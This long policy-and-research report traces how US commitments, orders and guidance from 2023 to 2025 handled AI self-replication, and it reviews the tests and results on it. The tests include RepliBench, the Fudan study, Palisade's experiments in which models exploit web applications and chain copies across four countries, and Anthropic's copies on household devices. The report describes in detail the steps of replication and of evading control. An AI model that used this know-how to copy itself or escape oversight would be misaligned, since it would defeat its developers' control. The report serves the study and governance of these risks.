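1. Misuse and loss of control are different dangers and call for different precautions.
2. Where the drafters explain a danger, they describe a person doing harm with a model's help, and the precautions they ask for are precautions against such people.
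3. They never describe a model acting against its developer's wishes, and they ask nobody to test what a model is inclined to do.
4. A short line without explanation takes its meaning from the text around it, so the self-replication line is about misuse too.

The distinction in the first step is sound. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods of making a model pursue the goals people give it plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that does what its user wants poses less risk of misalignment, but it will also help a user who wants a weapon. A document that dealt only with misuse would therefore leave out the risk of misalignment.

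However, the line between misuse and loss of control is less clear than the argument requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines misuse to include harm that incautious people cause by accident, as well as harm that malicious people cause on purpose. By that definition, an engineer who carelessly gives a model the means to copy itself has misused it, although many people would call the result a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that autonomous replication is relevant to both dangers, so money spent on testing for it helps address both.

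The second step correctly describes how the drafters explain danger in the biological and cyber lines. It also fits the research section of the first pledge, in which the companies promise to make their models more robust "against misuse". But it does not fit the line on societal risks, since a bank that uses a model in good faith to sort loan applications may unintentionally discriminate against some applicants. The heading of the pledge lists misuse alongside societal risks and national security, so the drafters did not use the word for all their concerns.

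The third step is the most persuasive. The July text does not contain the phrase "loss of control" or the word "alignment", the usual term for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. The European Union's later code of practice for general-purpose models explicitly requires companies to assess loss of control as one of four systemic risks.

A few phrases in the July text could be read as covering more than misuse. The companies promise research on interpretability, or how a model arrives at its decisions. This would be an odd priority if misuse were the only worry, because a company can already see what a criminal asked for and what the model answered. It would be far more useful for finding out whether a model behaves well only while someone is watching. But interpretability could also help explain why a model turned down a loan applicant, and the text does not specify which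 use was intended.

The title of the second pledge mentions "dangerous or emergent capabilities". Researchers call an ability emergent when it appears in a larger or better-trained model without anyone having aimed for it. OpenAI had discussed ARC's replication test under a similar heading in March, so the phrase may hint at self-replication, but knowledge of toxic chemicals can emerge in the same way. The text's example of a threat that companies should share information about is attempts to get round safeguards, which are made by people rather than by models. Under the fourth pledge, companies would reward outsiders who report weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", which could include a model acting on its own or just a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

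These phrases add only a little. The better reply is that the final step relies on the surrounding text to give the self-replication line its meaning, and that text is mixed. Only two of the five entries describe a person with harmful aims. The drafters had also used the phrase "the ways in which systems can" help someone in both the biological and the cyber line, and they could easily have asked about the ways in which copying could help a fraudster or a spy. Instead they made the model the one that acts. OpenAI and Sam Altman, the likeliest influences on the line, had also presented replication that spring as something a model might do for itself.

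So the argument does not fully prove its conclusion. The commitments explain AI risk largely through misuse, and most of the security measures they request are aimed at people. But they also list self-replication on equal terms with the other risks, and that ability would be dangerous whether a criminal or the model itself used it. The commitments do not specify which of these is the concern. A company could therefore meet this commitment by testing whether its model can copy itself, without testing whether it would try.

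### The first reactions

The Center for AI Safety was one of the few commenters in July 2023 to notice the line. In its statement of support, the center did not discuss how companies should test for self-replication, but it hoped that "binding and detailed commitments" would follow.

The researchers at CNAS commented on the fact sheet almost paragraph by paragraph, but none of them mentioned self-replication, partly because the fact sheet doesn't mention it either. But Fist and Caleb Withers had also consulted the full text, Fist for the scope clause and Withers for the rules on watermarking. Withers discussed dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. One example was a drug-discovery tool that researchers had "inverted" so that it found thousands of potential chemical weapons. Nobody could yet offer a similar example for self-replication, which may be one reason it attracted so little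 comment.

Fist welcomed the commitments but wanted companies to be able to show that they had met them, and warned that doing something "on paper" is different from doing enough of it to reduce a risk. That warning applies especially to a test that had no agreed method. Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step, provided that they led to binding regulation.

In its announcement, OpenAI reprinted the commitments in full, including the self-replication line, and said it would keep investing in techniques for assessing potentially dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* praised red-team testing and transparency reports in general terms but did not mention self-replication. It gave more space to the company's additional promises, such as lobbying for a national registry of high-risk AI systems.

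Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, criticized the entries on tool use and self-replication in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023). Bender said that they did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks" and suspected that they came from a belief that language models are a step towards a machine that becomes "sentient or autonomous and takes over". In the same article, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded".

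The evidence at the time supported Bender, since the one published test had found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating. But a test for an ability is useful before the ability arrives, and by 2025 researchers reported AI systems that copied themselves in laboratory conditions. The line on self-replication also doesn't depend on a belief that AI is sentient, since the Morris worm spread without a mind. Her objection is stronger as a point about priorities, because a company has a limited number of testers, and work on a speculative danger leaves them less time for bias or fraud.

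Nonnecke's complaint is harder to answer because the companies helped shape the text, and its wording let each of them decide how much testing was enough and which results to publish. Bender also guessed that Nvidia and IBM had not joined because they were less willing to go along with talk of AI takeover. Both joined in September, under a revised text that kept the self-replication line.

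## Self-replication in federal orders and rules, September 2023 to January 2025

Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023, under a revised text. On 30 October, President Biden added legal requirements by signing Executive Order 14110, which obliged developers of the largest models to tell the government about certain tests, including any on self-replication. That obligation lasted less than fifteen months. During that time, federal officials placed self-replication under several headings, some of them closer to misuse than the July list had been.

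### A revised text for eight more companies

The self-replication line in the White House's September text was the same as in July, but companies now had to give the five listed matters significant attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

The new clause makes sense for an image generator that can neither write nor run code. The July text named OpenAI's DALL-E 2, an image generator, as part of the frontier. Under a literal reading, OpenAI was to consider whether a better image generator could copy itself. Without the new clause, the same would have applied to Adobe and its image models.

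The clause is harder to apply to a language model. The company decides what is relevant, but testing is the main way to find out whether a model can replicate, so a company that skips the test because it believes its model can't replicate is assuming the result. The phrase "use case" gives companies even more discretion. A company might sell a model for answering customers' questions, which doesn't involve renting servers, but a buyer could connect the model to tools that let it rent one, much as ARC did with GPT-4.

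The drafters also changed which models the commitments cover, by comparing each new model with the company's own best model rather than the industry's. A new model from Cohere or IBM was therefore covered if it beat that company's previous best, even if it was well behind GPT-4. But a smaller model less capable than its company's flagship was not covered, even if the company had trained it specifically to operate computers.

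The two changes are probably related, because the new scope covered many models for which a replication test would be pointless, and the relevance clause let companies skip the test for those models. The White House explained neither change in its September fact sheet, which again gave only biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of risks that testing guards against.

The September documents do not apply the new wording to the first seven companies. The fact sheet describes a "second round" of commitments and names only the eight companies that joined that day. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were therefore still committed to the July text, which has a narrower scope and no relevance clause.

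Federal officials did not always distinguish between the two versions of the commitments. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up after the executive order, published draft guidance titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A note in it cites the September document simply as the White House's voluntary commitments. This suggests that some officials had come to treat the later text as the standard one, but the note could not change what Meta or Google had promised a year earlier.

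### What the executive order required

The official text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In section 4.2, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, very capable general-purpose models. The companies had to report:

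- their training plans, and how they protected the training process
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response

The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until NIST did so, companies had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four matters, which fairly closely match four of the five on the July list.

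| July 2023 pledge | Executive order | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Lower barriers to biological weapons for non-state actors | The order's list leaves out chemical and radiological risks |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws, or running a cyber operation | Finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them | It leaves out running an operation, and the remark about defensive uses |
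| System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events | It adds virtual events and leaves out interaction between systems |
| Capacity of models to copy themselves | Possibility of "self-replication or propagation" | It adds propagation |
| Societal risks such as bias | No entry | Discrimination appears elsewhere in the order |

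The order does not define "propagation". A computer worm propagates by spreading from machine to machine, so the word suggests more than making a single copy on one server. The drafters also no longer specified that the *model* makes the copies. Read literally, the new phrase could cover a self-spreading program that a model writes for a hacker, which would be an ordinary cyber risk. The drafters more likely still meant propagation of the model itself, because the phrase sits between tool use and safety measures on a list that closely follows the July one.

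The order required companies to report test results but did not require them to test, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report. In July the signatories had promised to test but had not promised to send the government their results. A signatory that kept its promise would therefore have something to report under the order. The reporting clause gave other developers no reason to run the test, and a company worried about a bad result could avoid reporting it by not testing.

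The order made a useful addition to the July text by requiring companies to describe the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved a model's results on the red-team tests. The government could therefore learn what a company did after a worrying result, which the July text had not covered. The order still did not specify any test result that would stop a release.

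Biden also did not assign anyone to build a test of self-replication. In Section 4.1, he directed the Department of Energy to develop tools to test for nuclear, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure and energy-security threats, among others. He also directed NIST to start work on measuring harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the examples. A company that wanted to test for replication in late 2023 still had to devise its own method or hire a group such as ARC Evals.

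### Which models it covered

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register text defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), that are useful in many settings and perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. It gives three examples of such tasks:

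1. making it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws
3. "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or by hiding what is happening

The third example has no counterpart on the July list. It comes closer to describing loss of control than anything in the commitments, and the drafters gave it the same rank as weapons and cyberattacks. The word "permitting" doesn't specify who does the evading, so the phrase could describe a model that deceives its own developer or a criminal who uses a model to hide from the police.

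The three examples do not include self-replication. A model that secretly copied itself to an outside server would fit the third, but one that copied itself openly might not, since that example mentions only deception and obfuscation. Such a model could still qualify in another way, because the words "such as" introduce the list.

The definition includes models whose developers have added safeguards against dangerous uses. A model trained to refuse to copy itself would still count if it had the ability to do so. The order therefore covered ability rather than inclination, as the July commitment on self-replication did.

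Biden also set a temporary threshold, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The threshold covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). The order separately required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or a little under twelve days.

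For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. The drafters evidently accepted that a small specialised model could be dangerous, but they set no lower threshold for models trained to operate computers.

Nearly a year after the order, the Commerce Department acknowledged that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Few if any of the models that people could use in 2023 and most of 2024 were large enough to trigger the duty to report red-team results, though companies that intended to train larger models had to report their plans.

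### The Defense Production Act

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law that helps the government make sure American industry can support national defence. The act lets the president demand reports from companies, inspect their records and take sworn testimony, so Biden did not need a new law from Congress.

It also meant that officials had to justify their questions by connecting a test of self-replication to defence, as the Commerce Department did when it proposed a permanent reporting system.

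On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. In September it published its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in the Federal Register.

Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau each quarter if it was training a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters after its last notification before it could stop filing. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters,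 and that answering would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

The bureau's explanation of the rule gives the fullest federal account of why the government wanted to know about self-replication. Officials wrote that the country had to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state actors using powerful models to threaten national defence, for example by developing weapons. They therefore wanted test results on biological weapons, software flaws, tool use, and self-replication or propagation. The government could use the results to decide whether it needed to counteract a dangerous ability or ensure that safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

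This clearly treats self-replication as a form of misuse. Earlier in the same explanation, officials discussed models that behave unpredictably and cause dangerous accidents, and a model that copies itself without being asked would fit there at least as well. They may have chosen misuse because the order had already grouped the four tests together, and it is easy to imagine an adversary using the capabilities covered by three of them. The choice is evidence of how the department understood self-replication in 2024, but only weak evidence of what the White House had meant in July 2023.

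The proposed regulation itself doesn't mention self-replication. It would have required companies to answer questions about "relevant AI red-team testing", but it did not list the four matters named in the order. The bureau could still have asked about replication, because the regulation's list of topics was only a minimum and ended with other information on safety and reliability. But a company's lawyer who read only the binding text would not have learned that the government wanted the results of replication tests.

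The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, recommended fuller quarterly reporting to give a more valid picture of red-team results, and a confidential channel for workers at the companies (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

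### Guidance on misuse alone

The order's list of four matters applied only until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming. After that, companies were to report the results of tests based on the guidance instead. NIST could therefore decide, in effect, whether self-replication stayed in the reports.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a July 2024 draft from NIST's AI Safety Institute, cites the institute's duty to write these guidelines. The draft covers only the risk that somebody deliberately misuses a model to cause harm, and a note excludes accidental harms to public safety. It recommends that developers begin by drawing up "threat profiles", each of which identifies a dangerous ability, a person or group who might use it, and the malicious task they might carry out.

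Such a profile would cover a criminal who tells a model to spread itself across rented servers, but not a model that copies itself during an ordinary programming job, because no malicious person is involved. The U.S. AI Safety Institute did not list self-replication even as a form of misuse. It also rewrote the order's example about evading human control to describe a model that could "aid deception and obfuscation". This settled the ambiguity in the order by treating the model as a tool and a person as the deceiver.

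In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which left deception out of its own examples of misuse. Evasion of control remained only where the institute quoted the order's definition. The new draft had appendices on applying the advice to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse, but none on self-replication or autonomy.

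Starting with misuse was defensible because testers had more earlier work on it to draw on. The institute admitted that its methods were still immature even for misuse. A single document that also covered models acting on their own might have given poor advice on both.

The order had linked the guidance to the reporting duty. If the institute had issued the draft as its only final guidance on red-teaming, the order's list would have lapsed, and the required test results would no longer have included self-replication. Commerce might still have asked about it as other safety information. The list did not lapse in this way, because the institute was still inviting comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

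Some commenters noticed the gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, accepted the limit to misuse but asked for later guidance on accidents and on models with the wrong goals. MIRI (2024) added that a malicious user could make those dangers worse, for instance by running a powerful model without proper security.

MIRI also objected to how the first draft described the limits of testing. The draft warned that a cheap test may make a model look dangerous when a more realistic one would not. MIRI pointed out that an easy test run with poor technique can also miss an ability the model has. ARC's first replication test had the same weakness.

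The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, raised a related concern about the second draft. IST (2025) described AI agents that start within their permitted role, gradually move outside it, and might work together to evade controls. It suggested that the subject might fit best under the draft's advice on monitoring misuse. The fit is poor because nobody is misusing the agents in this scenario, but no other part of the draft fits better.

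### Government testers and "system autonomy"

The AI Safety Institute also arranged to test models itself. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with two of the 16 signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement describes the tests as building on both the executive order and the voluntary commitments.

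The agreements could have supplied a tester who did not depend on the company for the method or the verdict, which the commitments had lacked. But the announcement mentions only "a range of risk areas" and does not say whether self-replication was one of them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the agreements were also not legally binding.

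Eight weeks later, on 24 October, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which made the institute the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The institute's tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", along with other risks as appropriate.

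Autonomy, a word missing from the July 2023 text, had thus become an official subject for testing. However, the memorandum's testing instructions do not mention self-replication, so a tester could study a model's autonomy thoroughly without checking whether it can copy itself.

The memorandum gave the institute 180 days to test at least two advanced models before their release, provided that companies cooperated. It was to check whether the models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously and whether they could automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous abilities. The second test is fairly close to self-replication and resembles ARC's task of setting up an open-source model on a new server, though a model copying itself would also need access to its own weights.

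"Malicious behavior" is again ambiguous. It could mean a fraudster instructing a model to run a scam unaided, or a model turning against the people who operate it. Elsewhere the memorandum acknowledges that AI could cause harm without malicious intent, and it mentions both accidents and deliberate misuse as risks.

The memorandum gave autonomy less support than the other subjects. It told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests for cyber threats, the Department of Energy to do the same for nuclear and radiological threats, and several agencies to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. It gave no agency a similar task for autonomy. It also told the institute to issue guidance on measuring biological, chemical and cyber abilities, but not autonomy. The institute could test a company's model for autonomy, but the company would still have no government method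 to follow in its own tests.

### What became public

There is no public record of any self-replication result that a company reported to the government under the order, largely because the Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing what they collect unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The Federal Register text of the proposed rule also treats the survey answers and later reports as confidential.

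The Commerce Department's silence is therefore almost no evidence of what companies did. They may have reported detailed replication tests, or they may have had nothing to report because they had run no such test or because none of their models had reached the threshold. Even the number of companies above the thresholds is uncertain, since the bureau estimated it at zero to 15.

Companies may describe failed safeguards more frankly if competitors will never read the reports, and the bureau called the information extremely sensitive. But confidentiality also meant that the order could not help outsiders check the promises of July 2023. The rule applied to the government's copy, so the proposal would not have stopped a company from publishing the same result itself.

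Under the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute was to share its results with the developer and other agencies, and to send the president a summary of its findings at least once a year. The first summary was due within 270 days, by 21 July 2025. The memorandum did not require a public version.

### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He used an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation ended the duty to report tests of self-replication. The proposed Commerce rule, which cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority, had not taken effect.

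A second order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order. That review would have included the October memorandum, which Biden had issued to carry out one of his order's instructions. The memorandum's deadline for testing two models was still three months away. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could ask companies for the same information again. The voluntary commitments were older than Biden's order and did not depend on it, so revoking it did not cancel them.

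## How self-replication is tested and what the tests have found

The July 2023 text named self-replication but left the companies to work out how to measure it. Researchers have since built several tests. In March 2025, a team at Fudan University reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. Nine months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, judged that models were still unlikely to do this in real-world conditions, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Both findings can be correct because the two groups tested different parts of self-replication.

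### The parts of replication

A model that copies itself without help has to do four things. It has to obtain money or computers, obtain its own weights, and get the copy running, which means installing the right software and starting both the model and its harness, the program that lets a model run commands and use tools. Finally, the copy has to keep running after somebody notices it or a bill comes due. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that AISI organised its test suite, RepliBench, around these four areas.

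Most suites score the parts of self-replication separately, because a test of the whole job gives every weak model a zero and doesn't show how close it came. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Megan Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals wanted a variety of indicators so that their results would not change abruptly when a single skill improved. A fully realistic test also carries legal and safety risks, since it might have a model defraud people or break into a stranger's server, and a success would leave a copy running somewhere the testers don't control. Outside researchers also lack the weights of GPT or Claude, so they cannot let those models try to copy themselves.

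Scores on separate tasks are much better evidence that a model can't replicate than that it can. A model that can't rent a server won't replicate by renting servers, whatever its other scores. Kinniment and colleagues therefore chose tasks they considered easier than real replication, so any model capable of replicating should pass most of them. But a model that passes every task may still fail when it has to do them in a row, because small failure rates compound. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right nine times in ten, it finishes the job only about a third of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35).

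### Twelve tasks in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, each made of a language model and a harness. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Each agent tried twelve tasks. One of the easiest was finding a password on the computer the agent was using. The harder ones included creating a Bitcoin wallet, setting up GPT-J (a freely available language model) on a rented server, and obtaining a student's university login by phishing. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails.

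The agents completed their task in 9 of the 48 runs, all on four of the simpler tasks. The best agent completed four of the twelve tasks. None completed the task closest to replication, which was to set up GPT-J, but one got partway by renting a large server and downloading some relevant code.

The agents often repeated the same failing action or made up a result, and they understood their own situation poorly. For example, when the researchers asked the Claude agent to make sure its harness would restart after a crash, it wrote a command that would have shut down both the harness and the agent if the real harness had been running on that machine.

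The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication, but warned that the result gave little assurance about the next generation of models. They also compared the released GPT-4 with an early version that OpenAI had given to outside testers. The released version completed a few more tasks. OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be more helpful and harmless, but is not known to have trained it to work autonomously. Ordinary product training may therefore improve this ability as a side effect. The difference also suggests that ARC's pre-launch tests of early versions slightly underestimated the released model's abilities.

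### DeepMind's tasks and RepliBench

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of "self-proliferation", a term from the May 2023 paper on extreme risks. According to the Fudan team's comparison of its own test with earlier ones, a model had to log in to Google's cloud service, start a machine there, move the weights of Mistral-7B, a small open model, onto it, and install a simple web-browsing agent that would respond to requests. Gemini 1.0, Google's flagship at the time, could do only a few of the key tasks. As in the GPT-J task, the weights belonged to a different model from the one being tested, so the results don't show whether Gemini could have obtained its own.

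AISI's RepliBench followed in April 2025 with 20 families of tasks. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of them, with a task counted as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance on each one will solve the task about half the time. Such generous scoring is reasonable for a dangerous ability, since an escaped system could keep trying, but it means that a very unreliable model can get a high score.

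AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for the five best models on RepliBench in the third quarter of 2025. The models did best on the early stages, where they had to obtain money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on the computers and keep their access. Air and colleagues report that the ability AISI measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked.

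By the spring of 2025, the signatories could use task suites from three different groups, so a company that ran no test could no longer fairly cite the lack of a method as the reason.

### Copies on a prepared machine

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* tested self-replication from start to finish. Each model ran in the same harness, was told to replicate itself on a second machine, and had ten trials with a time limit of 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the model's size. A trial succeeded if the model and its harness were both running on the second machine and answered a greeting.

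Two of the 11 systems that replicated themselves at least once, built on Mistral-Large and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in seven trials out of ten. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher general ability tended to replicate more often, with a correlation of 0.69.

The 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 appear to have been among the 11, since the paper compares how many steps each needed to replicate. Meta said in July 2024 that it did not specifically test for self-replication. Within eight months, a university had run such a test on Meta's models and got a positive result.

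The setting was easy, though. The researchers supplied the second machine, with a powerful graphics processor and basic software already on it, and put the login details in the instructions. The model's weights were in a folder on the computer it was already using. The models had to do only one of the four parts of replication, getting the copy running. Air and colleagues similarly describe earlier demonstrations as cases where the system already had access to its target.

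The Fudan researchers' test was harder than the company tests in one respect. The model had to copy its whole system, and that copy could in principle replicate again, whereas a copy of GPT-J or Mistral-7B installed by a stronger model could not. The researchers also left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so that the model had to notice what was missing.

The criticism and the reply together make it fairly clear that by early 2025 several open models could install working copies of themselves on a computer someone had given them. That satisfies the literal wording of the July 2023 commitment, but it is very little evidence of whether the same models could pay for a computer, break into one or keep access to one.

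### Breaking in as well as copying

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, made the task harder by giving the models no login details for the second machine. In the experiments that Air and colleagues published in May 2026, a model had to find and exploit a weakness in a web application on the target, gain control of the machine, and install a working copy of a language model and its harness. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments. The table covers attempts on the first target and excludes runs where the model refused.

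| Model | Released | Weights it copied | Working copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen's | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
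| Qwen3.5-122B | Open model | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open model | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights were out of reach on their developers' servers. The Claude and GPT rows therefore show how well a strong model can break in and install something. Only the Qwen rows show self-replication in the strict sense, and the smaller, newer of the two Qwen models did better.

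The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one run, it gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. One successful run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work. In the laboratory version with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% for the second link and 6% for the third.

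### Good at the parts, bad at the whole

Claude Opus 4.5 gives the best example of how misleading separate scores can be. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones in each run, four for gaining control of the target and four for installing the copy. In its 37 runs without a refusal, Opus 4.5 did as follows:

| Stage | Runs that got this far |
| --- | --- |
| Gained full control of the target (four milestones) | 37 |
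| Located the model files | 37 |
| Copied the weights to the target | 32 |
| Started the model there | 26 |
| Got an answer from the copy | 6 |

Opus 4.5 reached each of the eight milestones at least once, and 249 of a possible 296 (84%) across all runs. Either result alone would overstate its ability to replicate, since it produced a working copy in only 16% of runs. Most of the failed runs failed at the last stage, where 20 of the 26 copies it had started never responded.

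A suite of separate tasks might well miss a weakness like this. Each task normally starts from a clean state that the testers have prepared, so a model's mistakes don't carry over from one task to the next. In a complete run, a faulty setting from the first half hour may cause no trouble until the copy has to answer a question.

Testers need scores for each step as well as for the whole task, because the overall score alone can hide how close a model is to succeeding. A company that tested Opus 4.5 only on the whole task would have recorded 16% and perhaps relaxed, but the scores for each step showed that only one weak step kept it from a high success rate. Opus 4.6 came out three months later and got an answer from 29 of the 34 copies it started.

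### Cheaper and weaker computers

Palisade's copies needed servers with expensive graphics processors, which few machines on the internet have. Two other studies from 2026 examined whether replication could work on more ordinary equipment.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm controlled by an open model that can run on a single graphics processor. They released it on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. Over 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines. Not all of those machines ran the language model, so this figure overstates the number of copies of the model.

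In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of household devices, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). It found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps in replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two main experiments. In one, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, and *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives its speed as 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds. In the other, a model tried to spread through eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android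 devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. The smaller models could not carry out the full sequence of steps.

Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models kept improving at their historical rate. A replicator on devices that run small models would spread slowly, doubling in number over days, but would be hard to eradicate because nobody could shut it down from one central point.

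Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. Nolan reports three complaints: Anthropic's own testing software launched the AI programs, the researchers told the programs to spread, and the target machines required no login. The complaint about instructions is weak, because a test of whether programs can spread has to tell them to try. The complaint about logins is much stronger, because getting into other people's machines is a large part of replication. The researchers concede this, treating the results as an upper bound and writing that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as Saxton reports.

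### What counts as a copy

The studies so far assume that a copy contains the model's weights, or at least some model's weights. *Personality self-replicators* describes another possibility. An agent such as OpenClaw consists of a few text files, which describe its character and goals, and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model elsewhere. It can copy itself by copying only the text files, which is far easier than moving a huge set of weights. However, the copy depends on outside services, and the company that runs the model could cut it off. ARC's "copies" of GPT-4 in March 2023 may have been of this kind.

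A model might also reproduce by training a successor. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried several forms of this and found that small language models can reproduce and evolve, with selection improving them over generations. For now, it is technically and economically infeasible for a large model to replicate by teaching its offspring.

None of the main test suites covers either route. The July 2023 text doesn't exclude these routes. A company that tested only whether its model could move its weights would miss an agent that spreads as a few text files. The text-file route seems the more urgent omission, because companies already sell agents of this general type.

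### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the ability. The Fudan researchers argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind underestimated their models for this reason. They got positive results from open models that ranked well below the companies' flagships on public leaderboards, and they blame the harnesses, whose details the companies had not released. The argument is partly convincing, but the two sides also ran different tests. A model that fails to set up an account with a real cloud provider might still succeed when given a machine and a password.

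Better evidence that elicitation matters comes from within a single study. In Anthropic's experiments, small models got their set-up task right 45% of the time in the first generation. When they left notes for later copies, the rate rose to as much as 84% with no change to the weights, according to Nolan. Guan and colleagues similarly argue that earlier evaluations underrated small models, which could reason well enough but lacked technical knowledge that a harness can supply.

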